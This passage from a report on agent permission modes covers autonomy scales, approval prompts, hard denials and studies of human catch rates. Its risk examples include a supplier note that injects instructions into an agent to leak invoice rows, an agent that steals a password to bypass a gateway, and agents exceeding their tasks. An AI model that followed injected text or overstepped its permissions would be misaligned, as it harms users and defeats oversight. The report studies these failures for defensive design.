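This agreement is weak evidence, since companies copy one another and a short menu is easier to build. A better test would measure how often users pick a suitable mode when given three options and when given nine. But the two sides are arguing about different parts of the product. Users can choose from a short list while engineers and administrators work with the separate settings underneath, as long as the list shows which settings each name stands for. OpenAI's permissions page does this for "Ask for approval", listing the sandbox mode, approval policy and reviewer below the name.

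Another compromise keeps the full range of autonomy levels but limits how much autonomy some agents can have. *ARC* (2026), a compliance scheme for robots that is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' framework of the same abbreviation, has levels from A0 to A5. A robot that physically assists people is limited to A2 and needs live supervision, while one that keeps learning on site is limited to A3. The shop could apply the same idea by offering its hands-off mode only when the sandbox is on.

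### Two autonomy scales from 2026

Companies that write their own modes often start from a published scale. Two recent proposals separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do, but they put the dividing lines in different places.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme from ExxonMobil that rates an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and its allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. The autonomy level can't exceed the capability level, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers start at this maximum and move down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the agent.

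ExxonMobil applied the scheme to two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone (C4), but the company holds it at A3 because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data that depends on the drilling data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is rated C3 and may only give advice (A2), because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well can't be undone. These cases show that the scheme can produce a reasoned decision, but not whether the chosen levels prevented errors, since the paper doesn't compare the same systems at other levels.

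Shajari's levels, A0 to A4, belong to a profile for trading agents. In that profile, autonomy is only one of eleven parts of an agent's authority. Others include the permitted actions, financial limits, approval requirements and environment, which can be a simulation, paper trading or live trading. An agent might have the same autonomy level in all three environments but a much lower limit on live orders.

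| What the agent may do | Zheng and colleagues | Shajari |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | No level | A0 |
| Carry out a small task when a person calls it | A1 | No level |
| Advise or propose | A2 | A1 |
| Act with approval | A3, which also allows some unapproved actions | A2 |
| Act alone within set limits | A4 | A3 |
| Act alone and delegate to other agents | No level | A4 |
| Run operations under policies set in advance | A5 | No level |

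The labels can mislead anyone who compares agents across companies. At ExxonMobil, an "A2" agent can only advise, but in Shajari's profile it can place an order once a person approves.

Zheng and colleagues' ladder also has a problem at the bottom. An A1 agent may carry out a task when someone calls it, whereas an A2 agent may only make recommendations. If reviewers found the oilfield assistant too risky at A2 and moved it down to A1, it would gain permission to act. The paper reduces the danger by limiting A1 to local tasks whose errors the caller can correct, but moving an agent down a level should not give it a new power.

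Level A3 causes trouble for a different reason. It permits an action if a person approves it, if someone can reverse it, or if some other measure limits the harm. If the developer can easily undo an edit, the agent would comply whether it made the edit immediately or asked first. A risk committee can work with that latitude, but a product has to do one or the other, so the designer still has to fill in a mode table.

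Two parts of Shajari's profile can also seem to conflict. In one example, orders up to $20,000 need no approval, but an agent at A2 needs approval for every consequential action. A request must satisfy every part of the agent's authority, so the agent has to ask before placing a $5,000 order. This rule makes the profile the better model for a product's settings, although the evidence for it is narrow. Shajari's prototype passed 93 software tests, and its trading scenarios used a simulated broker. The tests check whether the software enforces its limits, not whether a trader would understand the levels. Shajari does not present the levels as universal.

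### When to merge or split modes

Two modes should be merged if their columns in the table have the same answers for the task category, because they then differ only in name. In the shop's scheme, "Read only" and "Step by step" differ while a developer is present. Overnight, every "ask" becomes "refuse", so both modes allow the agent only to read files. The shop should therefore offer only one of them for unattended jobs.

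If the columns differ, the designer should consider how many actions are affected and how much harm they could do. The shop's agent runs up to 12 × 15 = 180 commands a day. Suppose a proposed fourth mode matches "Hands-off" except that the developer must approve page fetches, and the agent fetches four pages a day. The new mode would change the answer for four actions out of well over a hundred, and a rule for page fetches could have the same effect. But two modes shouldn't be merged just because they rarely differ. A mode that differs only in who may release code might change one answer a week and still be worth keeping, because a bad release can overcharge hundreds of customers.

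A mode needs splitting when people move to a much broader one to get a single missing ability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user complaints about coding agents. One was that Codex's sandbox blocked access to the graphics processor, so users had to switch off all sandbox protection to run machine-learning jobs. Another user found the default too restrictive and full access too permissive, and asked for something in between. Osmani uses the term "permission laundering" for the general pattern, in which people tired of approving things give the agent far more access than the job needs. The complaints show that this happens, but not how often.

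Suppliers can add a mode between asking the user and approving everything. One version of Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists two modes for the data company's coding agent, one that prompts the user before new or risky actions and one that approves everything. Another version adds a third, marked as a preview, which runs routine actions and prompts the user only about those that look risky or don't match what the user wanted. In Codex's menu, "Approve for me" is between asking the user and full access. OpenAI intends its reviewer model to block actions that could do serious or lasting harm, such as deleting data or exposing secrets.

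If one team needs to write to a second folder, the administrator can add that folder to the sandbox instead of creating a new mode. An exception that most teams keep asking for probably belongs in a mode.

Mode names cause separate problems, and the worst example is "auto", which means something different in each product. In goose, the agent edits and deletes files freely. In Claude Code, a reviewer model checks actions. In Open WebUI, a chat interface that can also run other companies' coding agents, the agent reads freely but needs the user's approval to change anything on disk. Open WebUI's *approvals and plan mode* shows that when the product runs Claude Code, it translates "auto" into `acceptEdits`, which edits files without asking. Going by the two companies' documentation, a user who picked "auto" to protect the files on disk would lose that protection by switching to Claude Code.

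A name can also suggest too much freedom. Codex once had an option called `--full-auto`, which OpenAI described as a lower-risk preset in which the agent worked inside the project folder and asked before leaving it. *The --full-auto Deprecation* (Vaughan, 2026) wrongly says that the option removed all approval prompts and gave the agent unrestricted access to files and the network. Vaughan writes guides to Codex, so ordinary users are likely to misread the name too.

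It is more dangerous when a reassuring name hides a missing safeguard. Under Codex's `on-request` policy, the agent asks for approval mainly when a command needs the network or would reach outside the sandbox, and `danger-full-access` removes both limits. The name `on-request` still suggests that the user stays in control. Crosley points out that people who had combined full access with `untrusted`, so that the agent could do anything but had to ask each time, would lose most of their prompts by switching to `on-request`.

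Designers can catch these faults before release by testing the mode names on users. They show users only the names, describe five actions from the table, such as editing a settings file or fetching a page, and ask what the agent would do with each in each mode. If users expect a prompt where the table has "run", that mode's name needs to change.

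## Deciding where a person must step in

An "ask" in a mode table means a person will make a decision, but it doesn't specify when, or what the person will see. In the shipping repair, the developer could approve the agent's plan, its delete command or its finished code. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes three common patterns: approval before an action, review of the results, and escalation when the software detects a sign of risk. Prior approval can cover a whole plan, a single action or a move outside the agent's permitted area, which makes five kinds of intervention point. The sixth is interruption, which a person may need to use when the agent hasn't asked anything.

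| Intervention point | Example in the shipping repair | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The developer reads the proposed steps before any edit | Work on the wrong problem | Steps that nobody foresaw, such as deleting the database when two tests fail |
| Approving an action | She sees the delete command before it runs | That deletion | Harm from several actions that each look reasonable |
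| Approving a boundary crossing | The agent asks before it contacts a website outside the sandbox | Leaks and damage outside | Damage inside the sandbox |
| Escalation on a warning sign | The software pauses the agent after three failed repairs | Loops and unusual behaviour | Harm that produces no warning |
| Interruption at any time | She presses stop | Whatever the agent hasn't done yet | Whatever it has done, or does while nobody is watching |
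| Review of finished work | She reads the changed lines before release | The release of a bad change | Side effects of the work, such as the lost database |

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct when the user reviews the plan, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. In Claude Code's plan mode, the user can approve the plan, ask for more planning or edit the text directly. IMDA recommends such edits for complex cases, where they may be more productive than a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they catch more dangerous mistakes in plans, since people can reject a safe plan as a matter of taste, and most single commands are harmless.

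A plan also needs software to enforce it. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally starts auto mode, so one click accepts the plan and lets most of the steps run without further approval. A user who also wants to check the edits has to choose a different option. If the user started the session with `bypassPermissions` available, plan mode doesn't block edits. The model has instructions only to plan, but Anthropic says any edit it attempts will run without a permission prompt.

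Action approvals have a different weakness in long jobs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent that looks after programs on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. When a checkout service starts producing errors, the agent proposes a restart, and the engineer on duty approves it. But if the fault is in a database the service depends on, the engineer could approve one sensible-looking restart after another while the problem gets worse.

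The paper's remedy for such loops is a circuit breaker, software that stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. It trips after repeated failed repairs of the same component, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that started the job. IMDA suggests similar alerts for attempted unauthorised access and repeated failures to call a tool. Every such alert depends on a threshold. One of IMDA's examples of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median, and a rule set at that length would miss a route 1.9 times as long.

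Boundary approvals produce fewer requests because the agent works freely until it reaches the boundary, but people often give one answer that applies to all later requests. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time its file tools read something outside the folders it is working in. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, Claude Code doesn't ask again, so a decision prompted by one harmless file also covers every later file outside those folders.

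An interruption must work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that withdraws the agent's credentials, shuts it down, cuts its network access and ends its sessions. Since every action in that design passes through a gateway that checks credentials, the agent can't change anything afterwards, even if its program keeps running. But stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If someone stops a payment agent after 80 of 200 supplier payments, the accounts team has to find out which suppliers it has paid before anyone restarts it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, calls for a way to halt the system in a safe state.

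Reviewing an agent's finished work is enough only if nothing takes effect before the review. Podala Narasimha therefore advises giving agents a way to propose each change they could otherwise make directly. The agent writes the change, a person reviews and accepts it, and other software applies it and keeps the history needed to reverse it.

### Reversibility, outsiders, loss and ease of checking

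According to *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026), a guide from the software company PostHog, where a person must step in can usually be decided by asking whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | The agent works alone | The agent does the work, with a safety check before the final step |
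| **Hard to check** | A person judges drafts | A person does the work with the agent's help |

A PostHog engineer used an agent to rewrite the company's SQL parser, the program that interprets database queries. He barely read the new code because software could check its results. But every query at the company passes through the parser, so a mistake could have done serious damage. The team first ran the new parser in shadow mode in production, then switched to it in stages. Neither step required a person to approve individual actions, which suggests that a gradual release can sometimes replace an approval.

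Another engineer had to change an assumption behind every feature flag (a setting that turns a feature on or off for particular users). No simple search could find every place that relied on the assumption, and the change affected live customers. He did the core migration himself and gave agents the less critical work of copying the new logic into other programming languages.

Yoon's grid doesn't separate mistakes by size or by who suffers them. An email with the wrong delivery date is equally hard to recall whether it goes to one customer or to 3,000, but the second mistake is far larger. Effects on outsiders need their own check because outsiders can't stop the agent and may not know that one is involved. IMDA describes X0PA, a recruitment software company that leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. This protects job applicants only if recruiters also look at some of the applicants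 the agent ranked low.

IMDA's framework recommends human approval in four situations:

- **High stakes:** editing sensitive data, or making final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law.
- **Irreversible actions:** permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour:** for example, using a database outside the agent's job.
- **Limits set by the user:** for example, approval for purchases above a chosen amount.

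Designers can put most of these in the mode table in advance, but detecting unusual behaviour requires monitoring during the run. The entry for communications is so broad that it would cover a message to a colleague at the next desk, but designers can narrow it using the recipients named in the assessment record.

### The same action in different environments

Podala Narasimha bases approval requirements on both the type of action and the environment. The environments are development, where engineers build and try things; staging, a copy of the live system used for testing; and production, the live system itself.

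| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Propose (a change for review, or a trial run) | Runs | Runs | Runs, and a person reviews and accepts the change |
| Act (change something directly) | Runs | Runs and notifies | Needs approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The environment matters because a restart in development might interrupt one engineer, while the same restart in production could interrupt thousands of purchases. In the production column, the system refuses deletion outright and tells the agent to propose the change for review. Anthropic has made a reviewer model the default in Claude Code for many users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

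Classifying a tool call sometimes requires checking its arguments, the details supplied with it, as well as the type of action. Changing how many copies of a program are running is routine, but setting the number to zero switches the program off. The paper's sample policy therefore checks the arguments and refuses any request for zero copies.

That sample policy doesn't fully match the table. It allows restarts in production with approval but has no rule for restarts elsewhere, and it refuses by default. A restart in development would be blocked, although according to the table it should run. The paper calls its policies illustrative, but a product could easily have the same fault, so testers should check the software against every cell of the table.

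The table is also too strict for some deletions. It would require the developer's approval each time the shop's agent deleted its copied test database, although a mistake there would waste only ten minutes. The paper reports no measurements, so it offers no evidence on how many errors or approval requests the scheme would produce.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help with borderline cases. Let *p* be the chance that an action causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *k* the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is *p × L*. With a question, the reviewer stops a share *c* of the harm, so the expected cost is *p × L × (1 − c) + k*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

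*p × L × c > k*

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, for an expected loss of $5. Asking a person to approve it costs $1, or one minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Asking is therefore worth it only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of harmful actions ($1 ÷ $5). A reviewer who catches 90% saves $4.50 per question on average. In a study by Anthropic, paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking saves an average of $0.68, less than the $1 it costs.

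Even when the catch rate is low, it can be worth asking a person about the most dangerous commands. The shop's agent runs up to 180 commands a day. Suppose that the average chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, but that all the danger comes from ten commands that delete or send something. Each of those ten then has a 0.001 × 180 ÷ 10 = 0.018 chance of causing harm. At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking about one of them saves an average of 0.018 × $5,000 × 0.136 = $12.24. Questions about the other 170 cost $170 a day and prevent no harm. They may also make the reviewer less careful about the ten dangerous commands.

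Yoon argues that delegation should depend on the task and not on the model, because even a better model needs safeguards. The model does have some effect on the calculation, since a better one should lower *p*. If *p* fell to 1 in 10,000, asking the more careful reviewer would save only $0.45 and would no longer be worthwhile. But it is hard to know that *p* has fallen. An agent that causes harm once in 1,000 actions still has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing its first 1,000 without causing any. Until there is much more evidence than 1,000 harmless actions, Yoon's criteria are safer, because a designer can find out how to undo an action without waiting for it to go wrong.

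The formula leaves out the cost of wrongful refusals. Suppose the reviewer refuses 2% of harmless requests, and each refusal wastes $200 of work. The expected cost is 0.999 × 0.02 × $200, or about $4. This reduces the $4.50 saving to about $0.50, which is less than the $1 cost of asking.

A more serious omission is that the formula doesn't account for catastrophic losses. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000 and a 1 in a million chance of losing $5 million both have an expected loss of $5. The shop could absorb several $5,000 losses, but one $5 million loss might close it. Human review doesn't remove this risk, because even a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions misses one in ten. For losses that an organisation couldn't survive, the designer should remove the permission or cap the amount, regardless of the formula's result.

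The result also depends on whose losses count. If the shop pays for the reviewer's time but its customers bear part of the harm, a calculation based only on the shop's accounts will lead to too few questions.

Finally, the formula compares only asking and not asking, although a third option may be better than both. If the software copies a database before each deletion, a mistake might cost $50 instead of $5,000. Even a perfect reviewer would then save only $0.05 per question, so the backup makes asking unnecessary.

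### Stops that hold in every mode

Some actions are dangerous enough to need a safeguard whatever mode the user has chosen. Anthropic publishes a list of actions that no mode in Claude Code approves automatically. It includes:

- tools that the user or the organisation has marked "ask"
- tools that need an answer from the user
- deletion of critical folders with the `rm` and `rmdir` commands
- certain messages between sessions
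- some reads outside the working folders, if an optional setting restricts them.

The critical folders include the user's home folder, the system's top-level folders and the folder that the agent is working in. Claude Code also treats some ambiguous commands as critical deletions, such as a command that deletes everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the variable is empty, the command would start deleting from the top of the file system, so Claude Code applies the safeguard without first determining whether the variable is empty.

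Protected paths are a separate list of files and folders that the agent shouldn't change casually. They include the project's version history, files that run commands when a terminal opens, and most of Claude Code's own configuration. The safeguards on both lists change with the mode:

| Mode | Changing a protected file | Deleting a critical folder |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, `acceptEdits` | Asks | Asks |
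| `plan` | Reviewer model decides if available; otherwise asks | Reviewer model decides if available; otherwise asks |
| `plan`, with `bypassPermissions` available | Runs | Asks |
| `auto` | Reviewer model decides | Reviewer model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Asks |

A person doesn't always decide, even when the rule for an action is "No mode approves it automatically". In auto mode, the reviewer model can approve the deletion of a critical folder. In modes that show a permission prompt, a script attached to Claude Code can answer it. Protected files have no safeguard in `bypassPermissions`.

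The lists also omit many harmful actions. If the shop's test database were a single file in the project folder, `acceptEdits` would let the agent delete it with `rm` without asking, because that mode approves ordinary deletions inside the folder. Anthropic describes the critical-folder check only for particular delete commands, so a designer shouldn't rely on it to stop a script that deletes the same files another way.

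Claude Code blocks some actions in every mode without offering the user a choice. For example, it refuses if the agent uses `Remove-Item` in PowerShell, a command language common on Windows, to delete a system folder or everything in a folder. Deny rules, which users can add to block particular tools, also apply in every mode, and Anthropic's only stated exception is for a tool that ends the conversation. A deny rule is more reliable than an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload changes). The reviewer model follows such instructions, but Claude Code may drop them when it shortens a long conversation.

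Hard denials apply only in auto mode. Anthropic designed its reviewer model never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere they don't belong. Organisations can add their own rules. A user can still run a blocked action by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. A hard denial therefore doesn't protect a company from an employee who switches modes, and it works only if the reviewer model recognises the action.

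The most dependable stops don't rely on the agent's own software. Podala Narasimha puts one check in the gateway and another in Kubernetes itself, so the second still applies if the agent steals a password and bypasses the gateway. Under the shop's assessment record, its coding agent already can't have live passwords, so developers can change modes without giving it access to the live database or payment system.

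### What a valid approval needs

An approval is useful only if the person can see what will happen. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports two agent studies on a benchmark of simulated tasks with users and tools. Each study had 480 runs across three versions of the agent, one of which had to ask for confirmation before actions that the researchers had declared irreversible. In both studies, the confirmation prompt showed only the name of the tool. With a prompt like that, a customer could learn that the agent is about to cancel an order but not which order.

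The researchers later revised the prompt to show the exact change and all its arguments. They then tested the software with 16 calls that would change something, and the confirmation step ran every call that received a yes and blocked every call that received a no. They point out that this test doesn't establish informed consent. The earlier software also handled yes and no answers consistently, so its logs could have recorded approvals given without the necessary information. The user in these studies was an AI model, so the results don't show how well people understand either prompt.

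Once a person approves an action, the software has to make sure that the agent carries out only that action. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway holds the tool call while a person reviews the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the changes. The design ties the approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the tool and its arguments that changes if either changes. If the person approves deleting `test_orders` but the agent then tries to delete `orders`, the hashes won't match and the approval won't apply.

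Approvals in this design also expire, because circumstances can change while the command stays the same. A colleague might load useful records into `test_orders` half an hour after the developer agrees to delete it. The hash would still match, but the developer's approval would be based on old information. Each approval should work only once. Otherwise, an agent could use permission for one $500 payment to make the same payment twice, since both calls would have the same hash.

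In many products, one approval can cover many actions. When Claude Code requests approval to change its own configuration folder, the user can allow all such changes for the rest of the session. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for a session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. CodeBuddy limits the risk by prompting the user again if a later command looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches a documentation page, and CodeBuddy can require new approval if a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file.

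Exact approvals are safer, but the agent would have to ask again for every documentation page. It makes sense to reserve them for actions that are hard to undo or affect outsiders, and to let broader approvals cover routine reading.

The request must also be easy to understand. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs, and suggests that reviewers give written reasons for high-risk decisions. CodeBuddy adds plain-language explanations to complex commands. In IMDA's example, a command copies a database into a compressed backup file with the day's date in its name. According to the explanation, the operation is read-only and the original database won't change. The original is indeed safe, but the command writes to the disk, and a second run on the same day would replace the first backup. Reviewers should therefore see the exact command alongside the explanation.

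For the shop's "Step by step" mode, a request to delete the test database could look like this:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact command | `dropdb test_orders`, on the developer's machine |
| Effect | Deletes 1,200 made-up orders; no backup exists |
| Agent's reason | Two tests failed because the database is out of date |
| How to undo it | Run the setup script, which takes about ten minutes |
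| What approval covers | This command, once, within the next ten minutes |
| If nobody answers | The software refuses the command |

The last row follows IMDA's advice to refuse by default when reviewers are unreachable. The software should fill in the command and its effect by inspecting the tool call and the database. If the agent filled them in, it could repeat in the request a mistake about which database it was deleting, and the developer would have no way to notice.

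## How well people catch errors when asked to approve

Even a clear request for approval prevents harm only if someone reads it, understands it and is willing to refuse. In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people do so.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, where it asked for their approval in the usual way. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it caused no damage. Anthropic also checked whether its reviewer model would block the same commands.

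The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer model blocked 937 (89%). The model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the model allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

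If either the model or the tester could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the model alone. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the model still let 11% through. The testers refused only 5% of the commands the model allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. That 5% was just six refusals, too few for a precise estimate, but it suggests that routine approval is a weak backup for the model.

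Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the timing of that command was random, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

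With so many testers, the 95% margin of error for the overall result is only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the result describes people at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer who sees a command that would delete her own company's database has more reason to stop. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, although not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

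Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product that did better. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands each side refused, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real sessions, where 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of manually approved sessions. However, those figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged.

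The experiment is good evidence that people often approve a dangerous command when it appears among routine ones. It is much weaker evidence that the online shop's developers would catch 13.6% of such commands, so the shop should measure its own catch rate before using one in a calculation.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively, known as approval fatigue, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

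The approval rate can't show who is paying attention. Suppose 10,000 requests include ten harmful ones. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the requests, which is more than real users do. Two other reviewers could each refuse 300 requests, and so approve 97%, even though one caught nine of the harmful requests and the other caught only one.

A high approval rate can occur without fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer model approved 99.1% of real requests, yet blocked 90.3% of test actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% among Claude Code's users is just as ambiguous, because people may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

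Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time, so they are willing to say no to the agent. Plans are easier to judge than shell commands because they are written in plain language and concern what the user wants.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let any command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. The user's catch rate is zero for commands covered by such a rule, because no prompt appears.

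Some errors would get past even an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but a user who reads only the prompt can't tell whether the script installs a program or deletes a folder.

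### How supervision changes with experience

As users gain experience, they gradually shift from approving each step to interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops), and experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users are watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

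This is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't mean that users catch more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic's categories don't separate those from ordinary changes of direction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

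Users can only interrupt work they are watching, and they tend to be less involved in harder work. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Claude Code pauses for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which partly makes up for this. This helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

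Watching an agent closely can also distract people from manipulation on the websites it uses. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents operating websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision helped mainly because participants often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to follow the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and dividing their attention made them less aware of the manipulation.

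### Three independent experiments

An approval prompt usually shows one action, but the harm may depend on earlier ones. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless.

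*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help people catch such cases. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers per kind.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
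|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. The experiment also assumed that every summary was correct. In a separate test, the software that would supply the evidence for those summaries detected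 89.2% of violations, so a real prompt would sometimes omit the crucial fact.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Among them, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been preferences rather than mistakes, since a traveller might want the airport called.

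Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They approved 67% of the prompts they saw for those actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the rule-writers only saw prompts for actions they had marked "ask", and Yan recruited extra people for their group after the initial random assignment. Still, "never" would have protected them better than "ask", especially for private data. Every private-data action went beyond the assigned tasks, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for these actions and only ten chose "never".

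People in all of Yan's groups reported feeling highly in control, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the difference.

People can also miss errors when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had done. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

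Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

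| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | A request that broke the user's restrictions | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | An action beyond the assigned tasks | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 28%, then 51% |

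The experiment with the rarest errors had the lowest catch rate. The people and tasks also differed between experiments, so rarity may not be the cause, but a person who has just refused two requests has an obvious reason to read the next one. Harmful actions are rare in most real work, so a team that tests its reviewers with a bad request every few minutes will probably overestimate how well they catch errors in practice.

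### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent designs make such failures worse over time, because overseeing agents erodes people's ability to oversee them. A good reviewer has to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and stay alert. The agent does the work that would keep those skills in practice, and it produces more material than anyone can follow. Reviewers then take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

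The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers may count approvals as successes and use them to train the next model. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage less careful review. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't measure the effect.

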